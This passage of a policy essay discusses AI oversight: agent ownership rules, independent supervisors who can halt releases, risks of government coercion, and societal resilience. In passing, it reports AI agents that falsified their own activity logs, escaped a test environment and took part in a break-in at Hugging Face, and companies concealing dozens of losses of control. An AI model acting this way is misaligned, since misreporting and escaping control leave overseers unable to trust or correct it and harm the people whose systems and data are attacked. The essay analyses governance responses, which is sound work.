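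The proposal also requires each AI agent to have an owner, a stated purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. The monitoring system would keep the activity log, because OpenAI's agents had falsified their own logs. These rules fit the incident well, but naming an owner does little if one engineer is responsible for hundreds of agents. According to California's complaint, about 700 agents took part in the attack.

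### A supervisor with the power to stop

Rosenbacke and colleagues also want an independent team inside each company that can halt certain actions, which might include starting a very large training run, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or letting agents operate outside a test environment. A pooled industry fund would pay the team, and the person with the power to halt these actions would not report to the chief executive. Companies could begin by signing a contract. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their clearing house examine them and expel members that failed.

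Rosie Campbell testified that Microsoft released a model in India without waiting for OpenAI's safety board. A supervisor with the power to stop releases might have prevented this, but only if its authority extended to OpenAI's partners. The immediate benefit would have been modest, but the supervisor could use the same power to stop a more dangerous model.

A supervisor's power to block releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody had asked permission to let the agents out. The supervisor would have needed the power to stop a test already under way, and would have had to recognise a danger that OpenAI's own staff misjudged.

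A company could also weaken the arrangement by writing the list of actions so narrowly that it never applied, or by keeping the right to end the contract. Outside supervisors can also fail by relying too heavily on the company. American regulators let Boeing check its own work on the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes.

### When the government applies the pressure

An official who can block a model for safety reasons can also threaten to block it for other reasons. The Pentagon gave people reason to worry about this in 2026, when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

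The government had a reasonable argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use what they buy. But it could have acted on that argument by buying from someone else. The supply-chain designation exists to stop adversaries from sabotaging military systems through their suppliers, and applying it to Anthropic could drive away other customers. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), an article about the company's listing documents, puts "Trump risk" next to founder control in its headline.

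Courts gave Anthropic only uncertain protection. One largely sided with the company, but another upheld the designation. By then the dispute had lasted seven months, and a smaller company might have given in much earlier.

If the MONITOR Act had been in force, an administration in a similar dispute could have withheld approval for Anthropic's next model until the company dropped its limits. Congress could make this harder by requiring fixed safety criteria, deadlines, written reasons and fast appeals. Having more than one regulator also helps. California can sue OpenAI even if the White House objects, whereas a law that overrode the states could leave oversight dependent on one federal office. Reporting rules and audits are harder to abuse than licences because they don't let an official withhold something the company needs, but for the same reason they can't stop a dangerous release.

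### Resilience outside the companies

Another reply is that society should focus less on perfecting control inside AI companies and more on withstanding their failures. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that a group of economists, former policymakers and AI researchers has made resilience to AI crises one of five urgent objectives in a strategy for Europe. Resilience measures include better-secured software, backups that an intruder can't reach, and hospitals that can keep working when an AI service fails.

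Resilience helps whichever company fails, including one that no American regulator can reach. In the earlier example, five companies together created about a 0.25% annual risk of catastrophe. If better defences halved the share of failures that turn into catastrophes, the risk would fall to about 0.125%. To match that through governance alone, all five companies would have to halve their failure rates.

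The Hugging Face case partly supports this argument. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. But Hugging Face couldn't stop the intruders from accessing five customer datasets.

Resilience also shifts the cost of protection from the company that creates a danger to everyone who might suffer from it. Bonta objects in his complaint that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from unsafe experiments. Some harms would spread faster than anyone could respond. Outsiders can prepare only for dangers they know about, but according to California's figures, OpenAI had kept more than 50 losses of control from the public.
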